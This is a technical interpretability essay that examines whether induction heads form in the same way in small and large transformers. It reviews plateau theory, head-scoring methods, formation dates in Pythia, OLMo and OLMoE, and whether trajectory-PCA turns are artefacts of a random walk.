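In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) trained a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. The network was given eight labeled items and had to label a new item from the same class as one of them, with 32 possible labels in all. It slowly learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then it abruptly learned to choose the right one, and the attention pattern of an induction head appeared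 at the same moment.

Reddy tested whether the slow phase mattered by removing it. With only eight labels, every label appeared in every context, so guessing among the labels in the context was no better than guessing among all labels. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

Reddy's simplified model of the loss explains why. It has three quantities to learn: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the new item attends to the matching label, and how well the classifier reads labels. At the start of training, only the last of these has a gradient that can differ from zero. With L labels in total and N in the context, the size of this gradient is

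(L − N) / (L × (2N + 1))

This is about 0.044 for L = 32 labels with N = 8 in the context. When L equals N, it is zero and training starts at a saddle point. In the first case, guessing among the labels trains the classifier, and a trained classifier makes attending to the right label useful.

The two results are compatible if the effect of a partial solution depends on whether it builds something the full circuit needs. In Reddy's task, the partial solution trains the classifier, which the full circuit needs. In the Markov chain task, the early gradient pushes the first layer towards attending to the current symbol, but the full solution needs it to attend to the previous one. So training during a plateau may help build the full circuit or lead away from it, and the plateau's length alone doesn't show which.

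### The order in which the parts form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem enough to prove how the parts form. Their transformer has two attention layers and a final linear layer, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding them all into one stream. If the item vectors have length D, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64.

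Training provably changes only 19 independent combinations of these weights, however large D is. The proof uses symmetry. If rotating all the item vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Very few matrices stay the same under these rotations, so each block of a weight matrix reduces to one or two numbers, or to zero. The remaining 19 numbers are the model's pseudo-parameters.

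In their experiments, three of the 19 became large, and these three form an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- γ sends that label to the output.

Training only these three numbers, with the other 16 fixed at zero, gave almost the same learning curve and was even slightly faster.

A further proof shows that if only these three numbers can change, they always form in the order γ, β, α, from the output backwards. At first, attention is spread evenly over the context. With N item-label pairs, the resulting average contains a share of the right label proportional to 1/N, which is enough to train γ. The first layer's output also contains a small contribution from the preceding item, so β gets a gradient proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ have formed, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly.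 The total time grows with the square of N, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

These proofs make three strong assumptions: all weights start at exactly zero, every update uses the whole data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. Training on language data meets none of these conditions in full, and two comparisons show that the results do not carry over to it directly.

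In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to models trained on text, doubling the context size increases the number of training tokens needed by about 30%. But each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the number of updates falls by about a third. Muşat and colleagues suggest this may be because repeated words in real text tend to occur close together, which makes the effective context shorter than the full one.

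The parts also form in a different order. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, previous-token heads began to form in the stage before induction heads did, whereas in the theory the first layer forms last. This is probably because a previous-token head is useful by itself in natural text, where the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone. In the synthetic tasks, it doesn't reduce the loss until a later head uses its output. A part that is useful early doesn't have to develop from a near-zero gradient, so the plateau should be shorter.

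### What a plateau says about the circuit

The loss also stalls and then drops on tasks that need no induction. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers and output the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair (modulo 17). A single layer can solve this task perfectly without induction, but the loss still stalled before dropping. During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly and got most of the sums wrong, while its attention gradually moved towards the right positions. Gopalani and Hu saw plateaus and sudden drops in several other tasks, including multi-digit addition, running totals and counting how often each element occurs.

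They also intervened during training. Multiplying the attention weights at the right positions by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing them lengthened it. Starting with attention weights and embeddings from a trained model eliminated the plateau, while starting with a trained MLP layer made little difference. Learning where to attend was therefore the bottleneck, as it partly was in the induction experiments.

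The main model in these experiments had no softmax in its attention layer, and Gopalani and Hu show that plateaus do not require softmax attention. Parts whose effects multiply are enough to produce a plateau, as in the toy calculation. Reddy attributes abrupt learning to nested nonlinear steps, such as softmax, that create "cliffs" in the loss, which may be right for Reddy's network.

In judging Argument 6, a plateau followed by a drop counts as evidence that a model has learned something with interdependent parts. It does not identify the parts, which may be in the same layer. A circuit that uses Q-composition could produce the same curve as one that uses K-composition. The shape of the drop is no more informative, since the climb in the toy case takes about as long with two weights (2.2 units) as with three (2.0). The length of the plateau varies much more, but it depends on the initialisation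 and the data as well as the circuit. If a small and a large model both show a bump in the loss, both probably learned something compositional at that point, but other evidence is needed to show that they learned the same thing.

Clamping could provide some of this evidence. If clamping in a ready-made previous-token head removed the delay in a large model, that would be good evidence that the improvement depends on such a head. But the method requires a new training run for each part tested. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped iteration takes about three times as much compute as the same measurement on a checkpoint, though the total could be lower if the model learns the remaining parts quickly.

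### From synthetic tasks to natural text

Each synthetic task has one skill to learn, so nearly all of the loss depends on it. A language model's loss averages over many skills, so learning a narrow one barely changes it. A skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on 1% of tokens lowers the average by only 0.02 nats, however abruptly the model learns it. If a hundred such skills appear suddenly but at different times, the average curve can look smooth. Language models' mostly smooth loss curves are therefore compatible with many hidden plateaus, and the theory does not predict that any one of them will be visible.

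A visible bump in the loss therefore requires either one skill that affects many tokens or many skills that improve at about the same time. Induction is a good candidate for a single skill, since names and phrases recur in most texts. The theory of plateaus also makes simultaneous improvement plausible. If several circuits depend on the same part, such as a previous-token head, none of them can improve much until that part forms. Once it does, the gradients on all of them rise together. The bump would then appear when the shared part forms, and induction heads would be only one of the circuits that develop as a result.

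Direct evidence that plateaus in small models resemble the early training of language models is limited. Gopalani and Hu found that during a plateau, their small models represented different positions by nearly parallel vectors and often repeated the same token. They looked for the same signs in four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In all four, the average cosine similarity between positions (which is 1 for parallel vectors) rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few updates. The two settings therefore share a symptom of a plateau, but this result does not identify any circuit that ends it. The rise in similarity also occurs early in training across models of very different sizes, and it can occur without induction heads.

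## Scoring attention heads and dating their appearance

Olsson and colleagues also scored the attention heads, because a bump in the loss does not show which parts of a model changed. They define an induction head by its behaviour on random text instead of by its weights, so the same test works on a model of any size. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

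To measure prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. They repeat this block four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. Not counting that marker, position 30 holds the same token as position 5, so an induction head at position 30 should attend to position 6. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that the head gives to such targets, taken over ten sequences. The appendix of the 2022 paper wrongly describes the target as the token before the earlier copy. Aoyama and colleagues, who repeat a block of n = 50 tokens once, give a formula with the right target:

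prefix-matching score = average attention from position i to position i − (n − 1), over all i in the second copy

To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues take 25 random tokens and multiply what the head adds to the residual stream by the model's unembedding matrix to see which logits go up. The copying score compares the rise for the attended token with the rise for all tokens in the sequence. It runs from −1, where only other tokens go up, to 1, where only the attended token does. Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, so a head can score well on one and badly on the other.

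The tokens have to be random because ordinary text offers shortcuts. A model can predict "York" after a second "New" because it memorised the pair in training. A head might also attend to an earlier "York" because that word often follows "New", whether or not it did in this text. Two random tokens are very unlikely to be a familiar pair, so the head has to use what came earlier in the sequence.

The scores can still mislead. In a repeated block, the target in the most recent earlier copy is always the same distance back, so a head that always attends 24 tokens back would score well on prefix matching without matching anything. Testing several block lengths would expose such a head. The copying score also counts only a head's direct effect on the logits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one head that copies text literally and scores 0.75 on prefix matching and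 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helps with translation, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they guess that later layers process its output further. A strict cutoff on both scores would exclude the translation head, although it is a better example of the "fuzzy" induction that the main hypothesis needs.

### How the scores differ with model size

In every model with more than one layer, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly in the same window as the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues plot every head in the small models, but the largest model has 1,600 heads, so its plot shows a sample of 100, biased towards high scores. The plot therefore shows that induction heads appear in the largest model but not what share of its heads they make up.

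The scores separate the heads less sharply in the full-scale models than in the small ones, so a count of induction heads in a large model depends more on the cutoff. Olsson and colleagues checked both scores against measures computed from the weights and found good agreement, but only in small models. The scores therefore lack independent confirmation in the full-scale models, where they are hardest to interpret.

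The heads also form at different depths:

| Models | Where most induction heads form |
|---|---|
| Small, attention only | last layer |
| Small, with MLPs, 5 or 6 layers | more in the second-to-last layer |
| Full-scale, 24 and 40 layers | before the halfway point |

Other models roughly fit the pattern for large models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examines three induction heads in Pythia 410M, all in the first half of the model's 24 layers. The three heads it examines in the 12-layer version of GPT-2 are close to the middle.

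This difference matters because Argument 6 assumes that no measurement shows a change between small and large models, but depth does. The change may be harmless, since a two-layer model can only have induction heads in its last layer, while a deeper model can have them in more places. But a head in the last layer can affect only the output, while a head in layer 8 of 40 can also affect the 32 layers after it. The translation head is in layer 7, and its low copying score suggests that later layers do part of the translation. So the same kind of head may exist in both small and large models but have a different role in each.

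### Dates from three models with a billion active parameters

Public checkpoints let outside researchers date the appearance of induction heads in models that Anthropic did not train. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) does this for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Because the three models use a similar number of parameters per token, comparing them reveals little about the effect of size, but it does show how much the dates vary between training runs.

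Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, in which a random pair of tokens A B appears once and A appears again later. A head's score is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. A head passes if its score is at least 50, which requires putting about a sixth of its attention on B.

The number of heads that qualify depends heavily on the cutoff. Xu also measured the ratio for randomly chosen wrong targets, and 99% of those values were below about 2. In the final Pythia 1B model, 33 of the 128 heads exceed that noise level, but only three make up the induction circuit that Xu identified with the stricter cutoff. In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu counted between 3 and 11 induction heads in five models ranging in size from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to OLMoE. The count does not grow steadily with model size, since Pythia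 410M has 11 and Pythia 1B has only 3.

Xu sampled at most ten checkpoints per model, so each head's appearance can be dated only to a range, which the table gives in billions of training tokens. An attention sink is a head that puts much of its attention on the first token, whatever that token is.

| Model | Earliest checkpoint | Three induction heads above the cutoff | Half of all heads are attention sinks |
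|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.002 | between 1.1 and 6.3 | between 80 and 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | between 10 and 23 | between 117 and 264 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 | at or before 20 | between 104 and 419 |

Xu dates induction heads to 6, 23 and 20 billion tokens, but these are the upper ends of the brackets. OLMoE's bracket has no lower end because its first public checkpoint already contains the heads. For Pythia, another of Xu's measurements narrows the bracket. At 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head already has a ratio of 125, so the first head passed the cutoff between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Li followed two smaller Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. In both, previous-token attention jumped between the same two checkpoints, and induction followed in the same window.

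The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts the start of the rise at about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia's batch and context size. That is consistent with these observations, since heads pass Xu's cutoff later. OLMo fits less well. It takes in about as many tokens per update as Pythia but still has fewer than three heads above the cutoff at 10 billion tokens. This does not refute the formula, since the third head may pass a strict cutoff long after the first starts to rise, but it does suggest that something besides batch and context size affects the date.

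Even for one head, the date of appearance depends on the measurement. Xu also computed the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across the test sequences. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training, while the head's induction ratio was still below 1. The head had begun to specialise before it did induction, much as the circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' small model began to form before its effects were measurable.

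### Attention sinks come later

Sinks spread through each of these models after the induction heads had formed. In OLMo, they made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next sampled checkpoint. In the other two models, the share grew gradually. Xu estimates that sinks took 10 to 20 times as many tokens to appear as induction heads did in OLMo and OLMoE. The brackets allow a wider range for OLMo, from about 5 to 26 times. In Pythia, the first sinks appeared at the same sampled checkpoint as the induction heads, so only their later spread clearly came after the induction heads.

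Attention sinks eventually spread to most of a model's heads, but mostly much later than induction heads appear. This supports Olsson and colleagues' argument a little, because if every change in attention happened in one early burst, it would mean little that induction heads and in-context learning arrive together. Xu did not measure the in-context learning score, so the comparison does not show whether that score responds to the spread of sinks.

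Attention sinks also complicate the scoring. Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token in front of the prefix-matching test because some heads that match prefixes on real text score unusually low without one. They left the token out of the copying test by mistake, so some of the copying scores may be too low.

### The heads change after they form

The ability to do induction persists once it forms, but the heads responsible for it change. Xu compared the heads that scored above the cutoff when the first such heads appeared with those above it at the end of training. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with cutoffs between 30 and 100.

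In OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the overlap is low only because others joined later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, with their ratios falling from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In Pythia, a head that was absent at first ended with a ratio of 113.

Xu then ablated groups of heads to see whether those that lost the pattern still mattered. In Pythia, when the heads that later lost it first appeared, removing them lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all of them had become sinks, and removing them had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, one head had also become a sink and stopped mattering. Another had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. Removing that head still lowered accuracy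 by 3.1 points, a large loss because the model's accuracy on this task was only about 4 or 5% by then.

A third OLMoE head never passed the prefix-matching test for induction at any checkpoint and always attended to duplicate tokens, yet removing it reduced performance by 3.2 points. In the small-model circuit, a previous-token head supplies the keys and no head needs to find duplicates. The pointer variant that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, however, starts by finding the earlier copy of the current token. The ablation shows that some of the heads that matter for induction have a different pattern from the one in the standard account, though it does not show that OLMoE uses the pointer variant.

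Each of the three models comes from a single training run, so different heads might well drop out in another run. The main consequence for Argument 6 is that a phase change can show when a large model first became able to do induction, but it gives much less information about the heads that do induction in the fully trained model, hundreds of billions of tokens later.

### What sets the date

Aoyama and colleagues dated the heads more systematically. For each model, they took the best head's prefix-matching score at every checkpoint, fitted three straight segments to the curve (flat, steep, flat), and used the first bend as the date. The copying score bends at about the same time. The model's accuracy at completing repeated random text rises slightly later, because the correct token can climb from the bottom of the model's ranking to second place without changing the accuracy.

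The formula, based on 35 models, omits model size because its coefficient was almost exactly zero (p = 0.966). A model ten times larger would form induction heads after an estimated 0.6% fewer updates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% fewer to 33% more, so a moderate effect remains possible. The evidence is also weaker for the larger models, because all those above 350 million parameters belong to the Pythia family, and every Pythia model in the study had the same batch and context size.

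They also varied repetition in the training data by selecting pieces of natural text so that between 30% and 100% of them contained a repeated pair of tokens. At 30%, no induction heads formed. From 40% upwards, more repetition made the scores rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began (p = 0.12). With only seven settings, this result cannot rule out a real effect on timing.

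A further experiment separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token has the same successor as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, have the same successor as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on generated text with different values of the two, and the best head reached a prefix-matching score of 0.5 at roughly

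reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.37 if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, but 0.20 is enough if half are. Repetition therefore determines whether induction heads form, while batch and context size mostly determine when.

Changing the training data can also affect when induction heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used gradients to estimate how much each training sample contributed to these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless repeated characters. They then retrained the models on altered data. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. The scores eventually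 reached similar levels in both cases, so the samples affected how quickly the heads formed more than their final scores. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

This seems to conflict with the finding that repetition did not significantly change the date, but the definition of the date may explain part of the difference. If a curve starts to rise at the same point but climbs more slowly, its first bend stays where it was, but it reaches any given score later.

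### Models trained alike should coincide anyway

The small and full-scale models in the 2022 paper were trained on similar data, with nearly the same batch and context size early in training. These similarities alone could explain why their induction heads form in the same window, so the shared timing is weaker evidence of a common mechanism.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose models with the same mechanism share a window 95% of the time, and models with different mechanisms do so 10% of the time. A shared window then multiplies the odds of a common mechanism by 9.5. If a shared recipe raises the 10% to 80%, the multiplier falls to about 1.2.

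The prefix-matching test selects heads that do the same thing in each model, so the behaviour it dates is common to the models by construction. A large model could also have other mechanisms for using context, and the induction scores would not show when those formed.

The similar timing is still some evidence that large models do not reach induction through a longer chain of parts than small models do. In the theory of plateaus, a circuit with more interdependent parts can take much longer to form, so one might expect a longer chain to delay induction in large models. Large models do not form it later than small ones. However, the theory does not predict the size of such a delay in a real model, and a large model has more heads that could happen to start near a useful solution, which might offset the delay.

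When two measurements rise together within a single model, the evidence is of a different kind, because the shared training recipe does not by itself explain the coincidence. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, while the timing of its formation bears on whether the head caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the two could still have a common cause, since the model may be learning at this point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result.

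Chen and colleagues changed the training data to make induction heads form faster or more slowly, and in-context learning improved or worsened accordingly. They describe this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing because they controlled when the heads formed. But they did this by changing the amount of highly repetitive text, which could train any mechanism that uses repetition. They also tested only models with up to 160 million parameters.

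A better test across sizes would train a small and a large model with different batch sizes, chosen to predict clearly different dates, then swap the settings and train both again. If the dates for the heads and the in-context learning score shifted together in both models, the shared recipe could no longer explain the match. Aoyama and colleagues varied the recipe this way only up to 350 million parameters, and they measured the model's ability by its completion of repeated random text, which is close to the definition of an induction head. Nobody has yet varied the recipe this way and tracked the in-context learning score in models with billions of parameters.

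## Comparing training paths with PCA

A model's predictions could change in many ways without affecting its in-context learning score or its prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues therefore also tracked each model's loss on thousands of individual tokens and plotted the results in two dimensions. Their method, trajectory PCA, applies principal component analysis to many checkpoints at once, so each training run becomes a curve. Argument 6 relies on these curves looking alike in small and large models.

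### How to make the map

1. Choose 10,000 texts and pick one token at random from each. Keep the same texts and tokens for every checkpoint of every model.
2. Run a checkpoint on the texts and record its loss on each chosen token. These 10,000 numbers are the checkpoint's per-token loss vector.
3. Stack the vectors into a matrix with one row per checkpoint.
4. Centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean. Each entry then gives the loss on one token relative to the average for that token over all checkpoints.
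5. Find the directions in which the rows vary most, and plot each row's position along the first two.

A singular value decomposition does the last step. It writes the centred matrix as

X = U Λ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction made up of 10,000 weights, one per token. The first column is the direction with the greatest variance. The second has the greatest variance among all directions at right angles to the first. Multiplying X by these two columns gives two coordinates for each checkpoint. Λ holds the singular values. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the sum of all the squares gives the share of the variance along the corresponding direction.

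Comparing losses avoids a problem with comparing weights. Olsson and colleagues point out that two models can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two attention heads in the same layer moves a model a long way in weight space but changes none of its predictions. Models of different sizes don't even have the same number of weights, but each one yields 10,000 losses.

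Olsson and colleagues made separate maps for the small and the full-scale models. The small-model map combines 12 models with 200 checkpoints each, for 2,400 rows. The full-scale map combines six models with 14 or 15 checkpoints each, for 89 rows. The two maps have different axes, so "similar paths" means only that the curves have similar shapes.

The maps also weight parts of training differently. Most full-scale models have 15 checkpoints, with six from the first 1.1 billion tokens and six from well after 10 billion. In the small models, only about 20 of the 200 checkpoints come from the first 1.1 billion tokens, and training ends at about 10 billion.

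### The turn during the phase change

Olsson and colleagues report that the training path turns abruptly during the phase change in every model with more than one layer, but not in one-layer models. They conclude that whatever happens when in-context learning improves is the main departure from the basic course of training. They chose the phase change window from the rate of change of the in-context learning score and then marked it on the PCA plot, so their method did not guarantee that the turn would fall within the window.

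For the small models, they also studied this change without PCA. They subtracted the loss vector at the start of the phase change from the one at the end and scaled the difference to length one. Then they removed attention heads one at a time and took the dot product of this vector with the resulting change in losses. The product is negative for induction heads, so removing them partly undoes what the model learned during the phase change. Removing one head in the six-layer attention-only model has a similar effect, even though it is not an induction head and develops only in the second half of training. The team lists it as unexplained. They did not ablate the full-scale models, so this evidence does not extend to the map of those models.

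### A random walk makes the same shape

A turn on a PCA plot doesn't necessarily correspond to an event in training. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes how a 2016 workshop paper applied PCA to a network's weights over training and found strange oscillations. Some of the plots were Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates along two axes at once. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a random walk also produces these curves.

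In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random move that averages zero. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the moves are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose that a run has n checkpoints and that all the moves between them have length one and are at right angles. For each component, let u_t be the path's position along that direction at checkpoint t. Away from the ends of the run, these positions satisfy

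2u_t − u_(t−1) − u_(t+1) = u_t / λ

where λ measures the variance along the component. A cosine that completes k half-waves over the run, u_t = cos(πkt/n), is a solution, because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b. Substituting it gives

λ_k = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The variance of component k therefore falls as 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the total variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A two-dimensional plot captures 76% of the variance, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

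Over a run of length T, the first coordinate follows cos(πt/T), and the second follows cos(2πt/T) with half the amplitude:

| Fraction of the run | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 3/4 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, these points lie on a parabola. The second coordinate changes direction exactly halfway through the run.

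Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the predicted curves. The proof covers steps drawn from any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, provided the randomness extends over many more dimensions than there are steps. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift. The researchers also found a similar pattern in the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the plots of its weights looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had more variance. This comparison used weights, so it does not establish that losses behave the same way.

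The calculation also applies to paths that aren't random. Suppose a language model learns one new skill between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, and each skill lowers the loss on a different set of tokens by the same total amount. The moves are then equal in length and at right angles to each other, so the map shows a parabola that turns in the middle, even though the model learned at a steady pace and nothing special happened at the turn.

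*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn on the same problem in neuroscience. Signals that change smoothly over time are enough to produce oscillating components, even without right angles between steps, and very different datasets can have similar components.

### Where the full-scale models would turn anyway

The random-walk result predicts where the full-scale curves would turn if there were no phase change. Neither paper includes this calculation, but it requires only the checkpoint schedule.

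The full-scale models have checkpoints at every power of two from 2^5 to 2^17 steps, plus one or two final ones. The middle of the 13 power-of-two checkpoints is 2^11 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. With two final checkpoints, the middle moves to 2^12 steps, or about 4.3 billion tokens in the models that kept the same number of tokens per step. Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A path made of equal moves at right angles would therefore turn inside that window or just before it, whatever the model was learning. Even with only 15 checkpoints, the first two components of such a path would have 61.3% and 15.5% of the variance, almost the same as in a very long walk.

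The calculation assumes that moves between checkpoints are equal and independent, but real training meets neither condition exactly. Early in training the loss falls on nearly all tokens, so early moves partly share a direction. Moves also tend to shrink as learning slows, although the doubling intervals partly offset this. If the moves are at right angles but change gradually in length, the turn comes about halfway along the total length of the path, which may not be at the middle checkpoint. Adding up the distances between the loss vectors of neighbouring checkpoints locates that point.

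The assumption matters more for the small models. Their checkpoints are evenly spaced over about 10 billion tokens, so the turn would come at about 5 billion if every move between checkpoints were the same length. If the length of each move were inversely proportional to the number of tokens seen so far, the turn would come at about 0.7 billion. Both dates that the 2022 paper gives for the phase change lie between these values. The artefact could therefore coincide with the phase change, but the checkpoint schedule alone is not enough to predict that it will.

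The one-layer models are the best evidence against this objection. They share the other small models' training data, checkpoint schedule and map, yet their paths do not turn. The map's axes come mostly from the ten deeper models, so the contrast shows that those models share a change that the one-layer models lack. PCA on the one-layer checkpoints alone might still produce a parabola, so the contrast does not show that these models are free of the artefact.

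The in-context learning and prefix-matching scores are also evidence that the change in the small models is real. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for the full-scale models. The smallest of these has four layers, so the PCA plot has no one-layer control, and the checkpoints are too sparse to show precisely when the scores rise.

Even so, the phase change may well determine where the full-scale curve turns, because a large, sudden change in the losses lengthens the path and pulls its halfway point towards that change. But a turn there is likely with or without a phase change, so it adds very little to the evidence from the other measurements.

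### A turn that a separate measurement confirmed

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used trajectory PCA with better safeguards. They trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, on linear regression. Every sequence contains 16 pairs of an input x (eight numbers) and an output y. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights that determines how y depends on x, apart from some noise. The model has to infer the task from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. The number of tasks in the training data ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further model was trained on new tasks throughout.

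A model can do this in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and average them, favouring those that fit the pairs it has seen. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the weights from the pairs and also works for new tasks. Models trained on a few tasks went straight to memorising, while those trained on at least 362 tasks settled on ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first moved towards ridge regression and later turned to memorising.

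Carroll's team represented each checkpoint by its predictions instead of its losses. They used 512 sequences with 16 predictions each, which gives 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. All the sequences came from one task that was in every finite set of training tasks. They put the 2,203 checkpoints from each of the 24 training runs into one matrix and applied PCA.

The main plot shows the first two components, which captured only 27.5% of the variance. The first component closely tracked the loss on the test sequences, so it mostly showed how far training had progressed. The second roughly separated memorising from ridge regression. In runs with an intermediate number of tasks, the curve bent towards ridge regression and then turned away.

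Carroll and colleagues warn that a random walk can produce such turns. They treat this one as meaningful only because it matches a separate measurement, the loss on sequences from new tasks, which they had not used for the PCA. In the runs that turned, this loss fell and then rose again, and its lowest point coincided with the turn in the second component.

The timing of the turn is further evidence that it is not an artefact. The loss on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 of 150,000 updates with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. All these runs had the same checkpoint schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain why the turn came later when there were more tasks.

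The team also calculated what an ideal memoriser and ideal ridge regression would predict, and marked both on the map without including them in the PCA. These points show what the models were turning towards. The team measured each model's distance from the two solutions using all 8,192 predictions, so the result doesn't depend on the two-dimensional view. A map of language models could include similar reference points. The first could be a table of how often each token follows another, and the second could add a rule for repeating whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. If both small and large models turned from the first point towards the second, the turn would be much easier to interpret.

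Carroll and colleagues tested how the choice of checkpoints affects the map. Their main analysis combined evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones, which are closer together early in training. The logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone gave similar curves, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave fairly different curves. The number of test sequences mattered much less. The curves from 16 sequences resembled those from 512, which suggests that 10,000 tokens are probably enough for a language model.

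Checkpoint spacing is a problem for Argument 6 because the small and full-scale models in the 2022 paper have differently spaced checkpoints. Comparing the two maps therefore mixes the effects of model size and spacing. The curves may look alike because the models learn in similar ways, or because PCA often produces a turn whatever the spacing.

### Checks on a turn

The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* describes a random walk as the null hypothesis for any time series with memory, so a turn in a training path should differ from what a random walk with the same checkpoints would produce. The following checks would help separate the two explanations for the full-scale models in the 2022 paper.

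| Check | If checkpoint spacing sets the turn | If the phase change sets the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first four of 15 checkpoints and repeat the PCA | it moves to about 17 billion tokens | it stays near the window |
| Drop the last four | it moves to about 1 billion tokens | it stays near the window |
| Replace each move with a random one of the same length | the random path turns at about the same point | the random path may turn elsewhere |
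| Shift the phase change but keep the checkpoint schedule | it stays where it was | it moves with the phase change |

The token counts in the table assume equal moves and a constant number of tokens per step. The first three checks need only the saved loss vectors. If a random path with moves of the same lengths turns at the same point, the real turn could still reflect the phase change, but its timing would not be evidence of one. The last check needs new training runs, for example with a different batch size, which Aoyama and colleagues found affects when induction heads form.

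A more direct test skips PCA and compares the directions of the moves in all 10,000 dimensions. In a random walk, the cosine similarity between any two moves is close to zero. If training changed direction, moves before the window should point in similar directions, and so should moves after it, but the two groups should differ. This test can be run only on the small models, because the full-scale models have too few checkpoints.

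A fair comparison of model sizes would use checkpoints with the same spacing and span of training in both series. Keeping the small-model checkpoints that double from 50 to 6,400 steps leaves eight per model, and the full-scale checkpoints up to 2^13 steps cover a similar range. Since Olsson and colleagues used the same texts and tokens for both series, all these checkpoints can go into one matrix and share the same axes. Plotting the third and fourth components, and reporting the share of variance in each, would show whether small and large models separate in directions missing from the usual plot of the first two.

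The full-scale map also needs a one-layer model as a control, trained on the same data and saved at the same steps as the larger models. The control should go through PCA twice, once with the larger models and once alone. If its path turned between 2^11 and 2^12 steps even when analysed alone, a turn there in a larger model would not be evidence of a phase change.

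## What a shared path says about a shared mechanism

Suppose the turn on the PCA plot is real, and small and large transformers do change their predictions in the same order as they train. Argument 6 still has to get from models that behave alike to models that work alike. Two models can be the same at three levels:

| Level | Two models share it if | Example with induction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | they make the same predictions on the same texts | after "Vera Lind sang and Vera", both predict "Lind" |
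| Algorithm | they reach the prediction through the same steps | both link each token to the one before it, look up the current token, and copy what followed it |
| Implementation | the same kinds of parts carry out the steps, connected in the same way | in both, a previous-token head feeds the keys of an induction head |

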